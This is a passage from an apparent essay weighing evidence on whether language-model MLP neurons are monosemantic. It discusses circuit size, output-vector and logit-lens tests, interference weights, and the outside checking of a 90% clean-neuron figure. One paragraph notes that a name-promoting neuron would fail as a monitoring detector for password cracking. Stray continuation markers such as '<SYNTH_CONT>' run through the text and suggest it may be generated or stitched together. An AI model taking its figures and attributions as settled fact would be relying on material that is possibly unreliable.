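A small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. Two hundred neurons could control a verb's ending even if each also did several unrelated things in other contexts. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow task. In inneratom-ai's count, models of about the same size needed more than 100,000 neurons per token to keep their predictions on ordinary text almost unchanged. This may be because each token involves many behaviours, even if each behaviour involves few neurons.

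### Does the output side settle the question?

An MLP neuron has one output vector by construction, but so does an SAE latent, or an arbitrary mixture of neurons to which a researcher assigns a vector. Having one output vector is therefore no evidence that a neuron is interpretable. A researcher would also need to show that the vector stands for one concept and that later layers use it consistently. Random vectors would be a useful control for the one-concept claim. If people who didn't know which vectors were random also found a single concept in most readings of the random ones, we could learn little about neurons from the 1% figure.

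The output-side test measures something different from the tests on activating inputs, and either may be needed. A neuron that adds "John" is a sensible target for making a model output "John" more or less often. It would be useless as a detector of password cracking, because it would also activate on Bible passages. The output-side test alone would miss this flaw, which matters for monitoring.

Whether a neuron's contributions are related is a judgement, as it is for inputs. The tool and the evangelist share only a name, so one could say that the neuron contributes one concept, the name "John", or that it helps the model recall two unrelated things, a piece of software and a person. Reading the vector as tokens favours the first answer, because a single token can have several meanings. A neuron that promotes "bank" for both rivers and loans would also count as contributing one concept on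 this reading.

A lens that produces words can also miss whatever has no word. According to *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a survey of such tools, a lens usually outputs a distribution over tokens. But the paper that introduced the J-lens describes the concepts a model can put into words as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If a neuron adds "John" and also a signal that later layers use to keep track of open brackets, the lens may show only "John", and the neuron will look as if it contributes one thing. The true share of double contributions could therefore be above 1%, though Shone and Dunlap's interventions might catch some cases the lens misses.

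In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the opposite view, that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation in ways that depend on context. They state this as background without testing it, and they published before the studies by Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap. The two views may not differ much, since one vector with several downstream uses fits both.

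All the parts of a transformer communicate through the same limited residual stream, so a unit's output vector will overlap by accident with the input weights of many later units. These accidental connections can look large in the weights even if the two units are never active together. In the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Someone who infers a neuron's role from its weights alone may therefore list effects that never occur. Tracing circuits on real text, as Tigges and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but the results again depend on the choice of text.

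testingthewaters proposes a simple test of whether any of this is useful, which is whether an explanation of the neurons predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The companion study on steering and detection goes some way towards meeting this standard, because it compares neurons with other tools on practical tasks. The percentages of clean neurons don't, since one could label every neuron correctly and still predict the model no better than a careful reader of the prompt.

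People outside Goodfire also need to check the 90% figure, which comes from the company's own researcher. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about possibly acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Shone and Dunlap, who work outside the company, reached a similarly favourable conclusion, but with a different model and a different criterion. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly. The study will be informative only if it fixes in advance how weak an activation can be and still count, and what makes two jobs related.
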